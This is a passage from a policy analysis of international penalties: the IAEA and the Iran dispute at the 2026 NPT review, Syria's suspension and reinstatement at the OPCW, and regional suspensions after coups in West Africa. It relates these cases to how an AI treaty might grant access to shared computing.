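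Western diplomats answered that the Board could not support projects that might lead to proliferation. The European Union made the same point about Arak, a reactor that the Board had asked Iran several times to reconsider. This argument was good for Arak but much less convincing for the project on radiation treatment of cables.

In principle, a safeguards violation is not a political ground for suspending assistance, because the IAEA Statute explicitly lists it as a reason and inspectors supply the evidence. But governments vote on the finding. In September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela opposed and 12 members abstaining. A government that distrusts the voters can call such a result political even when the inspectors' evidence is sound. It can also point out that the agency's assistance programme kept funding projects in India, Israel and Pakistan,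 which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Boureston and Lacey propose two reforms, which would probably have opposite effects on this complaint. The first would write into the programme's guidelines that a state must meet its treaty and safeguards obligations, and perhaps belong to the NPT, before it receives aid. Because the rule would apply to every state and governments would know it in advance, a state denied aid under it would have less reason to feel singled out. The second would have the agency weigh a government's intentions by looking at its strategic environment, ideology and foreign policy. That test would probably do a great deal to confirm the suspicion that the programme is political.

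### The 2026 review conference

The parties could have addressed these questions at the review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. It took place in the aftermath of the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran on 28 February, and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

The dispute over Iran began on the first day of the conference. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States led a lengthy objection after the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial office. The delegates then spent four weeks on the text about Iran's nuclear programme.

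Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* quotes the version of 13 May. In it, the conference would have expressed concern about non-compliance with safeguards, supported a diplomatic solution, and called Iran's full cooperation with inspectors indispensable to "restoring confidence in the peaceful nature" of its programme. This was fairly close to the conditional reading, because it made other states' acceptance of the programme depend on inspection. Iran refused any text that mentioned concerns about its programme by name.

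The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, replaced this on 21 May with a much shorter statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, judged the new wording tougher in tone, though short of the explicit condemnation that some Western and Gulf delegations wanted. It added little legally, because Article II already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons while it is a party to the treaty. The word "never" arguably went further, since a state that has lawfully left the treaty is no longer bound by Article II. The statement did not address how a safeguards violation affects a state's right to peaceful technology.

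In the last draft, the statement was still in brackets, which mark disagreement. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the president had dropped an earlier passage about the attacks on Iran's inspected facilities. Viet decided not to put the document forward. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure mainly on the Iran conflict, but suggests that without that conflict another dispute might have caused it. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a separate decision on how to run future reviews.

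The conditional reading is awkward for its own supporters, as the closing speeches reported in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) show. The American delegate complained that other parties had "bowed to a violator's demands". Iran's delegate replied that the United States, Britain and France were themselves violating the treaty by refusing to eliminate their arsenals. His reply relies on the common description of the NPT as a bargain, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues that governments increasingly treat these obligations as separate. If they are instead parts of one exchange, a state that withholds technology from a violator has to expect questions about whether it has met its own obligations.

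The conference also worked by consensus, so the accused state could block any collective statement about its own rights. Six months after the conference failed, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still listed peaceful uses as an area of division. The next review is due in 2031.

### Do states claim AI as a right?

No treaty contains an equivalent of Article IV for AI, but governments have begun to use similar language. China has gone furthest. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it asserted that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain.

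This resembles the first paragraph of Article IV much more than the second. It asserts a freedom to develop AI and objects to interference, but does not oblige anyone to supply chips or models. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, takes a similar position in its 2025 report, which criticises countries that seek an advantage through "export controls and technological blockades". The report argues that these measures have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and have made states less willing to cooperate. It also has a chapter on equality in developing and applying AI. A government could consistently object to obstruction in this way without sharing its own AI resources.

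UN texts give states even weaker grounds for a claim. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote, a US-led one on trustworthy AI for sustainable development and a Chinese-led one on capacity building. Later that year governments agreed a Global Digital Compact that also covers AI. In these texts, access is a goal for governments to pursue through cooperation and voluntary funding. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so a state that lost its training programme could cite them for support but could not sue to enforce them.

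Human rights law offers a better legal basis. The 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. But this right belongs to people, so a suspended government could hardly invoke it to recover computing time for its ministries. Patients, however, might have a reasonable argument against losing a diagnostic model because of what their government did. The United States has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

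Developing states have other reasons to want more than goodwill. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) bases its argument on fairness and bargaining power. Wiaterek and Snoeij report that these states emphasise control over AI for their own development, and they suspect that "sharing" may just mean dependence. They are also sceptical of international promises, because developing countries seldom received the medical products that others made from their genetic resources, and remain behind in space technology despite the UN's call to explore space for the benefit of all humankind. They therefore look for governments with bargaining power, such as India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. On this view, a large market is worth more to a state than a legal right.

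A freedom is also harder to distinguish from a claim on others in AI than in nuclear energy. Iran could exercise its freedom by building its own centrifuges. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the production of AI chips have between one and three. A freedom to develop advanced AI is of little use to a country that those few firms are not allowed to supply. Governments that assert the freedom are therefore likely to later claim a right to the chips.

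Belfield's own proposal, a "Secure Chips Agreement", would let states import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of advanced AI. Under Article IV, an accused state can say that it keeps its right until somebody proves a violation. Under Belfield's scheme, a state would have to earn its certificate first, and an importer that let inspections lapse would lose access even if nobody had proved that it built something forbidden. China would presumably regard this as the kind of barrier it opposes. The agency would also have to both share benefits and monitor compliance, a combination the IAEA has found difficult.

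### Three ways to draft the benefit

Suppose an AI agreement offers its members time on a shared computing pool. The drafters could describe this benefit in three ways.

Drafters could give every party a right to a share of the pool. The treaty body could then withhold a share only if the treaty expressly allowed it or the party had committed a material breach, and it would owe reparation if it withheld one wrongly. A cautious body might hesitate for months over an ambiguous violation. Poorer states would like this wording. The states that supply the chips probably would not, because they would be promising hardware to countries whose conduct they could not predict.

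Drafters could instead give the right to every party that meets its obligations, so that a violator loses access because it no longer qualifies. To avoid the gaps in Article IV, the condition should expressly cover the supply of computing time, name the inspection duties as well as the limits on training, and identify who decides whether a state qualifies. A governing council would be more likely than a technical secretariat to be accused of political interference, though the suppliers may insist on a vote.

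The third choice is to leave the benefit out of the treaty, and let the supplier provide it as a revocable service by contract, perhaps for a year at a time. The supplier can then decline to renew without proving a violation. This looks like the strongest penalty, but it has a weakness that a little arithmetic makes clear. Let b be the yearly value of the benefit, p the chance that a state loses it in a given year while complying, and q the chance that it loses it after a violation. What a violation costs the state is then

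(q − p) × b.

The figures below are invented. The benefit is worth 10 a year, and keeping the agreement's limits costs the state 7.

| Legal form | Chance of loss while complying (p) | Chance of loss after a violation (q) | Expected benefit while complying | Cost of violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0% | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Right conditional on compliance | 5% | 80% | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Revocable service by contract | 35% | 95% | 6.5 | 6 |

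The unconditional right attracts the state but barely deters it. The contract is the most likely to cut off a violator but deters less than the conditional right, because a state that expects to be cut off even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. Under the contract, the state also would not join for the sake of the benefit, which is worth 6.5 to it, less than the 7 it would give up. The ranking depends on how reliable the supplier is. If a complying state lost its contract only 5 per cent of the time, it would lose 9 by violating the agreement, more than under either right. Some suppliers may be that reliable, but few governments would count on it. Washington tightened its chip rules again in November 2026, and supply guarantees, which could lower the risk, have their own difficulties.

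Drafters could make the freedom to develop AI within the agreement's limits a right, and make computing time and other shared services conditional on compliance. The right would not require suppliers to provide anything, and it would answer China's main complaint. A suspended state could still build ordinary models on its own machines, so it could not claim that the penalty had taken away its right to develop AI. In return, leading states would have to accept that they could not use the agreement to hold back a rival that kept to the limits, and some of them may want the agreement for that purpose.

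## What did Syria's loss of its vote achieve?

The OPCW's penalty against Syria in 2021 withheld no aid, so nobody could object that Syria was losing equipment or training it had a right to. Syria was the first member to lose its voice rights since the organisation began work in 1997. President Bashar al-Assad's government had ignored the OPCW's demands before the penalty and still had not met them when rebels overthrew him in December 2024. His successors cooperated and recovered the vote in July 2026, although they had not finished the work the OPCW had set as the condition.

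### From three attacks to a vote

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared a stockpile, which other countries helped remove and destroy, but the gas attacks continued. A joint UN-OPCW investigation held Syrian forces responsible for several of them before Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members created their own team to name the perpetrators.

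The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. According to the suspension decision that OPCW members later adopted, Syrian warplanes dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, affecting at least 76 people. On 25 March a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the hospital, affecting at least 30. The team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria was responsible, a lower standard than criminal courts apply. As the specialist website The Trench noted, the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

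Syria could not undo those attacks, but it could still correct a false declaration. If it had dropped sarin in 2017, it could not have declared and destroyed all its weapons by 2014. On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council therefore gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still held, and settle all 19 open questions about its original declaration.

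| Date | Step | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2020 | The Council makes its request, by 29 votes to 3 with 9 abstentions | 0 |
| 20 July 2020 | The Director-General writes to Syria's deputy foreign minister and offers help | 11 |
| 7 October 2020 | The deadline passes | 90 |
| 14 October 2020 | The Director-General reports failure | 97 |
| 21 April 2021 | The Conference suspends Syria's rights | 286 |

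OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2 on Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020) reports that Syria had not answered the Director-General's letter and had completed none of the three measures in that decision.

Syria's deadline and the Director-General's report took up about a third of the 286 days. The OPCW spent the other 189 waiting for the full Conference, which decides on suspensions and normally meets once a year. Because of the pandemic, it had split its 2020 session and held the second part in April 2021, four years after the attacks. The wait need not have mattered for a penalty meant to pressure a government, since Syria could have used the time to comply, but it did not even reply.

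According to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021), France proposed the suspension with the backing of 46 states after negotiations on a consensus text failed. Nine days before the vote, the investigators had published a second report, in which they blamed a Syrian helicopter for a 2018 chlorine attack on the town of Saraqib. The Conference adopted the suspension by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria, Russia, China and Iran were among those opposed.

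The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, so 68 votes would have been enough. If abstentions had counted, it would have needed 91 and failed. The 87 votes in favour came from fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members, and 57 members did not vote at all. FDD's *OPCW Member States Hold Syria Accountable for Chemical Weapons Use* (2021), a brief from a Washington research institute that favoured the penalty, criticised Mexico and Cameroon for supporting the Council's request in July but abstaining on the suspension. India, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates also abstained.

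### What Syria lost and what it kept

The decision took away three rights:

- to vote in the Conference and the Council;
- to stand for election to the Council;
- to hold office in the Conference, the Council or their subsidiary bodies.

Syria remained a member and still had to declare and destroy its weapons and let inspectors in. It could also still attend meetings and submit documents, as noted in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* by Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a group that documents abuses in the war.

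The OPCW had good reason to leave those duties in place, because it believed Syria was hiding weapons and inspections were the only way to find them. Expulsion, which the Convention does not allow, would have given Assad an argument for keeping inspectors out. The UN Security Council had separately ordered Syria to cooperate in 2013, but Russia could veto any attempt to enforce that order.

Losing its vote did Syria very little harm. A vote in the Council matters only to a state that sits on it. The ban on holding office probably helped the other members more than it hurt Syria. In May 2018 Syria took its turn as president of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where governments had negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the American ambassador walked out in protest. The ban ensured that Syria could not cause a similar protest by holding office in the OPCW.

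### Did Assad's government change its conduct?

The OPCW Secretariat's 152nd monthly report on Syria, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), records that Syria completed none of the three measures within the 90 days and had still completed none by May 2026. Since 2014 inspectors had raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration and resolved seven. That left 19 open, the same number as in 2020, although not all of them were the same issues.

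Talks about the declaration had broken off in early 2021, shortly before the vote, and did not properly resume until 2023 because Syria refused a visa to one of the OPCW's experts. In OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council referred in October to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government. About three years and seven months of that obstruction came after Syria lost its vote.

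There was no further gas attack on the scale of Ghouta, but military strikes and a ceasefire each explain this better than Syria's loss of its vote does. The last gas attack of the war to cause mass deaths, at Douma, took place in April 2018, three years before the suspension. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical sites a week later, and from March 2020 a ceasefire reduced the fighting in the north-west.

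The suspension was unlikely to make Syria comply. The OPCW wanted Assad's government, which denied every attack, to declare the sites behind the Ltamenah bombings. Doing so would have meant admitting to the bombings and giving evidence to investigators who were collecting it for criminal trials. Few governments would do that to recover a vote, and Assad also had Russia's protection in the Security Council.

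### A new government and a looser condition

When Assad fell on 8 December 2024, Syria was still bound by its treaty obligations because the suspension had left them intact. The OPCW could therefore start work under the new government without first negotiating Syria's return to the treaty. Its Director-General, Fernando Arias, visited Damascus in February 2025, and his teams began visiting suspected sites the next month.

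Inspectors found that Syria had hidden a great deal. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the Secretariat now had information about more than 100 others. Samples from buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent. The new authorities handed over dozens of boxes of documents, and in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. However, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

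Restoring the vote took longer. In July 2025 OPCW (2025) still stated that Syria would recover its rights only once the Director-General had reported every measure complete. In October the Council suggested that the Conference reconsider the suspension if progress continued. On 28 November the Conference adopted OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Council decide on reinstatement, "taking into account any progress made". Both decisions state that they create no precedent.

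On 15 June 2026 Syria amended its original declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. On 9 July the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, exactly six years after its request to Assad's government. Qatar proposed the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026) that the consensus followed consultations led by Qatar. Syria had been without its vote for a little over five years, and for 19 months of that time the penalty applied to a government that had not carried out the attacks.

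| | Condition set in April 2021 | Position at reinstatement in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites behind the Ltamenah attacks | Syria declares all of them | Syria has declared one more production facility; the Secretariat has not reported this measure complete |
| Remaining chemical weapons | Syria declares all of them | Syria has declared what inspectors recently found; the search of suspected locations continues |
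| Open questions about the declaration | Syria resolves all of them | 19 remain |
| Test for reinstatement | The Director-General reports that every measure is complete | The Council weighs the progress made |
| Who restores the rights | The Conference | The Council |

The original condition, set in 2021, was not met, but there was a fair case for relaxing it. The OPCW had written it for a government that knew where the weapons were. The new government had to search for them with incomplete records, few experts and little equipment, and the Council recognised that air strikes had made the search harder. The condition was also stricter than the treaty, which allows suspension only until a state "undertakes the necessary action". A government that has opened its sites and begun destroying weapons can reasonably claim to have done that, even if it has not finished.

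The main argument against the change is that a condition deters less if members will later settle for part of it. The next suspended government may expect the same treatment, whatever the two decisions state about precedent, and its allies will cite Syria. But the OPCW kept its oversight. On the same day, the Council approved a plan to verify the destruction of weapons at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus, and arrangements to inspect two storage sites. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the OPCW justified reinstatement by a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall. A violator that stayed in power could not easily give that reason.

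The prospect of recovering its vote probably had little to do with the new Syrian government's cooperation, which began months before anyone proposed returning the vote. Syria's mission to the OPCW was inactive for nearly a year, until November 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*. For much of that time, Syria could hardly have used a vote. The government also had larger rewards to hope for. The day before the Council acted, the United States announced that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, Newsday (2026) reported.

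Practical help mattered more than the suspension. By May 2026 governments had given or pledged €64.3 million to the OPCW's fund for its Syrian missions, and the Secretariat had listed the equipment, expertise and training that Syria lacked. Syria's two governments fit the two theories of compliance fairly well. Assad's government could have complied but chose not to, and the penalty was far too small to change its decision. The government that replaced it wanted to comply but lacked the means, as the Chayeses would expect. Because the suspension had taken only Syria's voice rights, such as its vote, the OPCW could still provide the help.

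Syria's chemical weapons are now being destroyed for the first time since 2014. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference on 24 November that a team had found more suspected equipment early that month, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article for Syria's state news agency. She wants the OPCW eventually to treat Syria like any other member.

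### Defence of a norm, or a gesture?

Supporters of the suspension mostly defended it as a message to other states. Britain's ambassador called it "a measured response" that protected the Convention and the organisation. On this argument, a member that gasses civilians should not help judge whether others comply, and letting it do so weakens the ban for everyone. FDD called the decision overdue and a first step towards restoring the norm against chemical weapons. The suspension could send this message even if Assad ignored it, because it put 87 governments on record as holding Syria responsible.

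It is hard to show that Syria's loss of its vote deterred other governments from using chemical weapons. The United States has since accused Russian forces of using a choking agent in Ukraine, and Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in 2024. Both governments deny it. If the accusations are true, the penalty on Syria did not stop them, though nobody can count any attacks that other governments decided against.

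L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the suspension as "largely symbolic" but says it sent Damascus a political signal. "Largely symbolic" seems right about its material effect. Critics in 2021 called the suspension politicised. Syria's delegate said the allegations were fabricated, and Russia's ambassador to the UN claimed that Western governments really wanted regime change. Many opponents also questioned whether the OPCW had the authority to name perpetrators, a task its members had given it by a divided vote in 2018.

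Evidence found since Assad's fall has weakened part of this criticism. It confirms that Syria's declaration was false, which was the violation the Council had asked Damascus to correct. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the American delegate described the weapons awaiting destruction as empty M4000 bombs and rockets (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Investigators had identified the same type of bomb, the M4000, at Ltamenah.

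Russia welcomed the return of Syria's rights at the same meeting but still doubted that the former government was responsible for everything inspectors had found. It pointed out that armed groups had held much of the country and that Islamic State had used chemical weapons. But Islamic State had no air force, so the 42 aerial bombs probably did not belong to it. The new government has an interest in blaming the old one, and the discoveries do not by themselves prove who attacked Ltamenah. The main evidence on that question is still the investigators' 2020 report.

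The charge of selective punishment is harder to answer. In August 2020, while Syria's 90 days were running, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent. FDD proposed that the Council give Russia a 90-day deadline modelled on Syria's. The Council did not, although 17 of its members had joined a statement condemning Russia over the poisoning.

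## Does suspension reverse coups?

The OPCW has suspended one member. Regional organisations suspend members much more often, usually because of a military coup. In *Good to know exiting an international organization*, a summary for Good Authority, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas count 101 suspensions between 1939 and 2022. Almost 70 per cent followed what they call political backsliding, which covers coups, seriously flawed elections and large losses of democracy or human rights.

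Coups are a hard test for this penalty because the organisation wants the new rulers to give up power, and an officer who has overthrown a president may go to prison if he does. Most violations of an AI agreement would be easier to reverse, since a government can stop a forbidden training run and stay in office. Coups are easy to detect, however, because they become public within hours, without inspections.

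### Four sets of rules

The African Union (AU), the West African bloc ECOWAS, the OAS and the Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British territories, all suspend governments that come to power by force.

| Organisation | Trigger | Speed | What the state loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | A coup, a seizure of power by rebels or mercenaries, a president who refuses to leave after losing, or a constitutional change that blocks a transfer of power | Usually days; up to six months' grace before further sanctions | Any part in the Union's activities |
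| ECOWAS | An abrupt end to democracy, or massive human rights violations | No fixed period; usually days | Seats in decision-making bodies |
| OAS | Overthrow of an elected government, or another unconstitutional break in democratic rule | Once diplomacy has failed; six days for Honduras in 2009 | Seats in the assembly, councils and conferences |
| Commonwealth, under its 1995 programme | Serious or persistent violation of its political principles, above all a coup | Ministerial meetings at once; the rest after up to two years without progress | All meetings, and technical assistance |

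The African Union's 15-member Peace and Security Council decides whether to suspend a member. *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy* (Hellquist and Palestini, 2020), an introduction to seven studies of regional organisations, attributes the AU's frequent use of sanctions partly to a narrow trigger and an undemanding procedure. The narrow trigger did not cover presidents who rigged elections or rewrote constitutions. An African charter that took effect in 2012 made those offences grounds for sanctions too. It also bars people who carry out a coup from standing in the election that is supposed to end their rule.

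Before suspending a state, ECOWAS can refuse to back its candidates for international posts or to hold meetings there. A suspended member must keep paying its dues. Unlike the AU, ECOWAS can also do serious economic damage, because its members trade across open borders and eight of the 15 members it had until 2025 shared a currency and a central bank.

The OAS has used its clause against a coup once. Honduran soldiers put President Manuel Zelaya on a plane to Costa Rica on 28 June 2009, and the other members unanimously suspended the country on 4 July. The new government had tried to leave the organisation the day before, but the OAS did not recognise its right to do so. Zelaya never returned to office to finish his term. Honduras held its scheduled election in November, and the OAS readmitted the country in June 2011, after he had come back from exile.

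Only the Commonwealth's rules explicitly include the loss of technical assistance in the penalty. The Commonwealth excluded Fiji from ministerial meetings within days of a coup in December 2006. It fully suspended Fiji in September 2009, when the coup leader, Frank Bainimarama, refused to promise an election by the following year. Bainimarama won an election in September 2014, and the Commonwealth lifted the suspension.

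Many international organisations have a suspension clause. Of the 11 regional organisations that Hellquist and Palestini compare, eight have formal rules for sanctions against members, and all of those except the Arab League also have a clause on democracy. The Caribbean Community and the Central American Integration System have no formal sanctions rules but have still suspended members.

### What the data show

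Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas looked for every departure from 534 organisations by 198 states since 1914. They count an organisation only if it has at least three member states, a founding treaty and a secretariat, which excludes bodies such as the UN Human Rights Council. No common register of departures exists, so they searched news archives and checked the results against organisations' own records. They found 488 exits, of which 387 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions. They combined the statistics with six case studies based largely on fieldwork and interviews, according to Duck of Minerva's interview with them, *6+1 Questions* (2026).

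Suspensions are therefore rare, at a little more than one a year across all these organisations. The annual number rose from the late 1990s to a peak in 2013 and then fell. The data stop in 2022, before the coups in Niger and Gabon. Because they come from a newspaper search, they probably omit some suspensions from obscure technical bodies.

Almost 80 per cent of suspended states later return to the organisation. This figure overstates how often suspension succeeds, because organisations sometimes readmit a state that has not met the conditions, as the OPCW did when it restored Syria's vote. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that exits sometimes prompt changes within member states but rarely produce deep ones on their own.

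*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that firms that rate political risk for investors are more likely to downgrade a country after it leaves an organisation or loses its membership. Other states are also less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A suspended government may therefore pay more to borrow from private banks, even if it lost only its seat at summits.

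It is unclear how much of this cost comes from suspension. Four out of five exits in the data are withdrawals, so an average over all exits mostly describes states that chose to leave. A coup also frightens investors whether or not the country is suspended. To isolate the effect of suspension, researchers would need to compare countries that had similar coups but were treated differently, and the organisations' reasons for treating them differently would distort that comparison.

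### Which governments escape

Organisations often do not punish members that backslide on democracy. Donno (2010), in *Who Is Punished?*, found that regional bodies' responses to violations of democratic norms vary greatly, even in democratic regions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explained part of the variation in a 2019 article. Their summary in *Replication Data for: Credible Commitments?* describes tests on suspensions and charter commitments from 1980 to 2010. Members shielded geopolitically important states, particularly those with large oil reserves. Suspension was also less likely where the organisation's size and voting rules gave more governments a chance to block it.

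In their later work, a large economy and alliances with regional powers also protect a government. Organisations with more democracies among their members are more likely to suspend for backsliding.

In April 2021 rebels killed Chad's president, Idriss Déby, and a military council led by his son took power, although the constitution named the head of parliament as successor. The African Union (AU) did not suspend Chad, which exports oil and was then France's main military partner against jihadist groups in the region. Six weeks after the takeover in Chad, the AU suspended Mali, which had just had its second coup in nine months.

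Oil does not guarantee protection from suspension. The Commonwealth suspended Nigeria in 1995 after its military government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists, but Western governments never stopped buying Nigerian oil. The Arab League suspended oil-rich Libya in 2011 for attacking protesters, and then Syria. Both decisions surprised von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, since most of the League's governments were autocracies that might face similar protests. Hellquist and Palestini, citing a study of the League, attribute the decisions to the Gulf monarchies' interest in their own survival. They also note that the votes fell short of the unanimity the League's rules required.

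Shielding some governments from suspension weakens the threat for anyone who can expect the same protection. An officer planning a coup in a country with oil and a powerful ally has reason to think neighbouring states won't suspend it. Shielding also lets governments that are suspended complain of double standards.

### Niger in 2010 and in 2023

Niger has been through suspension with opposite results, thirteen years apart.

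In 2009 President Mamadou Tandja of Niger held a referendum that let him stay in office beyond his final term. ECOWAS asked him to postpone a parliamentary election, and suspended Niger in October when he went ahead. Tandja, one of the few sitting presidents ECOWAS has punished, did not give way. Soldiers led by Salou Djibo overthrew him on 18 February 2010, and the AU suspended Niger the next day.

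Djibo's government then did what the two organisations wanted. It appointed civilians to advise on a new constitution, held a referendum on it in October 2010, and barred junta members from standing for office. An opposition leader, Mahamadou Issoufou, won the election and became president in April 2011. Both organisations readmitted Niger that year.

Suspension probably helped in Niger in 2010, since it gave the officers a clear goal and coincided with the loss of foreign aid, on which the budget heavily depended. But many Nigeriens had welcomed the removal of a president who had broken the constitution, and Djibo, the junta's leader, had promised early on to leave, so the penalty reinforced a course the junta was already taking.

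On 26 July 2023 the head of the presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tiani, overthrew Issoufou's elected successor, Mohamed Bazoum. This time ECOWAS began with measures far beyond suspension. Within four days it closed its members' borders with Niger, stopped commercial and financial transactions, froze the state's assets at the regional central bank and threatened to use force unless Bazoum returned within a week. Nigeria cut off the lines that supplied most of Niger's electricity. ECOWAS formally suspended Niger from its decision-making bodies only in December, because until then it still treated Bazoum as president.

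The sanctions hurt Niger, which missed debt payments and cut planned spending for the year by about 40 per cent, but its rulers did not release Bazoum. ECOWAS did not carry out its threat to invade, and Mali and Burkina Faso announced that they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. In April 2024 China's state oil company agreed to advance Niger $400 million against future oil sales, and Russian military instructors arrived the same month. China and Russia, over which ECOWAS had no influence, replaced some of what Niger had lost. In March 2025 Tiani took the oath for a five-year term.

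### Suspension with and without closed borders

ECOWAS often imposes economic sanctions together with suspension, so a state's return to elections, or its refusal to hold them, cannot be attributed to suspension alone. The four West African states that had coups between 2020 and 2023 allow a rough comparison, because ECOWAS treated them differently.

| State | Suspended by ECOWAS | Economic sanctions | Elections | ECOWAS membership |
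|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020, and again from May 2021 | Closed borders and a financial freeze, August to October 2020 and January to July 2022 | None; in July 2025 a law gave the coup leader five years, renewable | Left in January 2025 |
| Burkina Faso | From January 2022 | No closed borders, though ECOWAS threatened sanctions | None; in May 2024 the rulers gave themselves five more years | Left in January 2025 |
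| Niger | From December 2023 | Closed borders and a financial freeze, July 2023 to February 2024 | None | Left in January 2025 |
| Guinea | From September 2021 | Travel bans and asset freezes for the rulers, later limited financial sanctions; no closed borders | December 2025; the coup leader won | Stayed |

Mali is the most informative case because ECOWAS imposed and lifted economic sanctions twice while the country remained under military influence. In 2020 the junta accepted a nominally civilian president and promised elections within 18 months, and ECOWAS reopened the borders. The officers removed that president in May 2021. ECOWAS then suspended Mali without closing the borders, and by the end of the year the junta proposed staying in power for up to five more years. ECOWAS closed the borders again in January 2022. Six months later it lifted the sanctions in return for a promise of elections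 by February 2024, but Mali did not hold them.

In these cases, economic sanctions won concessions that suspension alone did not. The concessions were promises, and Mali's rulers broke them after ECOWAS lifted its economic sanctions in July 2022. ECOWAS kept Mali suspended, but that evidently gave the rulers too little reason to keep their word.

Burkina Faso's first junta also agreed to a two-year transition timetable, even though its neighbours had not closed their borders. The sanctions on Mali may have worked as a threat to it. Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in a second coup in September 2022, at first accepted the timetable and then dropped it.

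Economic sanctions also caused a political backlash that suspension mostly avoids. Large crowds demonstrated in Bamako, Mali's capital, against the measures of January 2022, and the junta presented itself as the defender of the nation. Hellquist and Palestini describe this as a familiar reaction to sanctions, in which the punished government gains support at home. Higher food prices are more likely to provoke this reaction than a minister's exclusion from a summit. The border closures also failed to stop all trade, since Mali could still use the ports of Guinea and of Mauritania, which is not a member of ECOWAS.

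Guinea's election does not show that the milder treatment worked better. Its ruler, Mamady Doumbouya, could expect large revenues from a new iron ore mine, had good relations with Western investors, and held the vote when he was sure to win. With only four countries to compare, any of these differences could explain the outcome.

### Three members walk out

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced on 28 January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS. They accused it of imposing inhumane sanctions, failing to help them against jihadist insurgents and serving foreign powers. The ECOWAS treaty requires a year's notice, and their departure took effect on 29 January 2025. By then they had formed a confederation, the Alliance of Sahel States.

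Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a United Nations University paper, interpret the Sahel withdrawals as an attempt to save face after suspension. They see most withdrawals from international organizations as a bargaining move, and part of the Sahel case fits. Four weeks after the announcement, ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, although Bazoum was still a prisoner and no election was in sight. West African leaders spent the rest of the year asking the three states to stay. The threat to leave therefore changed ECOWAS's policy more than the sanctions had changed the three states' policies, though ECOWAS also gave humanitarian reasons for lifting the sanctions.

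The three states then left ECOWAS anyway, and they lost little at first. They kept their common currency, and the free movement and trade that come with it, because these belong to a separate monetary union with five other West African states. ECOWAS also asked its remaining members to keep recognising the three states' passports and admitting their goods on the old terms until further notice. Their only definite loss was their place in the institutions from which ECOWAS had already suspended them.

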